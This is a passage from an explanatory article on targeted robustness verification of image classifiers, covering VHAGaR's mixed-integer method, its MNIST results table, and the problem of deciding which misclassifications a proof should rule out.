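In the two-neuron network, let the input be any number and let it change by up to 0.5. To the left of 0, the network predicts t only below −11/9. Only inputs below −0.72 can reach that region, and their confidence in a is less than 0.45. To the right of 0, no input labeled a is close enough to a region where the network predicts t. A confidence in a of at least 0.45 therefore rules out t. Ruling out b takes a confidence of about 0.55, because an input near −0.41 has that confidence and a change of 0.5 brings it to the border with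 b. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, a designer can therefore rule out t, but not b, for every input that meets the threshold.

VHAGaR solves this as a mixed-integer program with two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. The program maximises the first copy's confidence in y while requiring the second copy to score t above every other label. The maximum is the highest confidence at which the confusion is still possible. Using two copies doubles the number of 0-or-1 variables, so VHAGaR also does the following:

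- It adds known relations between the copies. If the change only blackens one corner of the image, for example, neurons that receive nothing from that corner have the same value in both.
- It runs a gradient attack on up to 10,000 starting inputs at once, looking for confident inputs that a permitted change can turn into t. The best one gives the solver a lower bound.
- If time runs out, it returns the lower and upper bounds reached so far.

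On two of the networks, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times as fast as the same program without the added relations or the attack.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran the targeted version for every pair of labels, with a limit of three hours per pair. The table gives averages over the pairs, with confidence as a percentage of the highest value that the network can reach for the original label:

| Network | Allowed change | Smallest safe confidence | Most confident image in the dataset | Time |
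|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | L∞, 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | L∞, 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | L∞, 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 166 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 30% | 0.8 min |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | L∞, 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 min |

The fourth column matters because a guarantee is useful only for images that reach the required confidence. In the third row, the safe confidence averages at least 49%, but the most confident image in the dataset reaches only 30%, so for a typical pair of labels the property is true but applies to no image in the dataset. One reason is that VHAGaR covers every possible input, including meaningless noise that the network classifies with high confidence. For the black square, the safe confidence is well within the range that real images reach.

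The results also differ between targets. On the 550-neuron network, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen blackened a 5 × 5 square near the middle of the image. An input classified as a 5 could not be misclassified as a 4 if its confidence, measured as a difference between scores, exceeded 2, but ruling out a 0 required a confidence above 13. For images classified as 0, they tested small patches all over the image, first with 1, 2 and 3 as separate targets, then with all nine wrong digits allowed. The network was most vulnerable at the centre, where the digit is, but in the nine-digit test, changing a patch of the background could also mislead it.

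Once VHAGaR has found a bound, checking a new image takes only one run of the network, to see whether its confidence is high enough. VHAGaR can find bounds only for small networks.

### Who chooses the target

The obvious objection to all these methods is that someone has to know in advance which mistakes are dangerous. With a cost matrix, that is the person who deploys the classifier. For affinity robustness, someone has to define the groups of labels, whereas in top-k robustness the network's scores determine which labels belong together, whether or not confusing them is harmless. The user of ViTaX names one alternative label for one image, and the user of VHAGaR can name one or more target labels.

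If the network is already trained, a verifier can check every label separately, and the user can decide afterward which results matter. With VHAGaR, ten labels give 90 pairs, which take at most 270 hours of solver time when run one after another. For training, the user has to decide beforehand which confusions matter. The penalty that Zhang and Evans use ignores confusions with cost 0, so a user who later decides that one of them matters may have to retrain the network.

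Researchers get little practice in making this choice from standard benchmarks. Zhang and Evans call MNIST and CIFAR-10 toy datasets with no obvious cost matrix that reflects a real security problem, so they made up matrices for their experiments. Their results show that training can follow a given matrix, but don't show whether people can choose the right one.

A cost matrix also depends on the true label, which nobody knows when the classifier is in use. If the network already classifies an unmodified malicious program as harmless, the row for "harmless" lists the wrong labels to exclude. The true label is known for labelled test data, and Xin and colleagues set the radius to zero for any image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. The resulting figures describe how a classifier performs on a test set, but they don't certify each new decision.

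The network can still predict wrong labels that the user leaves out of the proof, and an attacker will look for a useful one. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a stop sign whose nearest wrong label is "No Passing". They treat that confusion as low-risk and instead check whether the network can predict "60 km/h". But a car that reads a stop sign as "No Passing" may also fail to stop. To prevent that, the designers would have to rule out every label that lets the car drive on, which for a stop sign could be nearly all of them.
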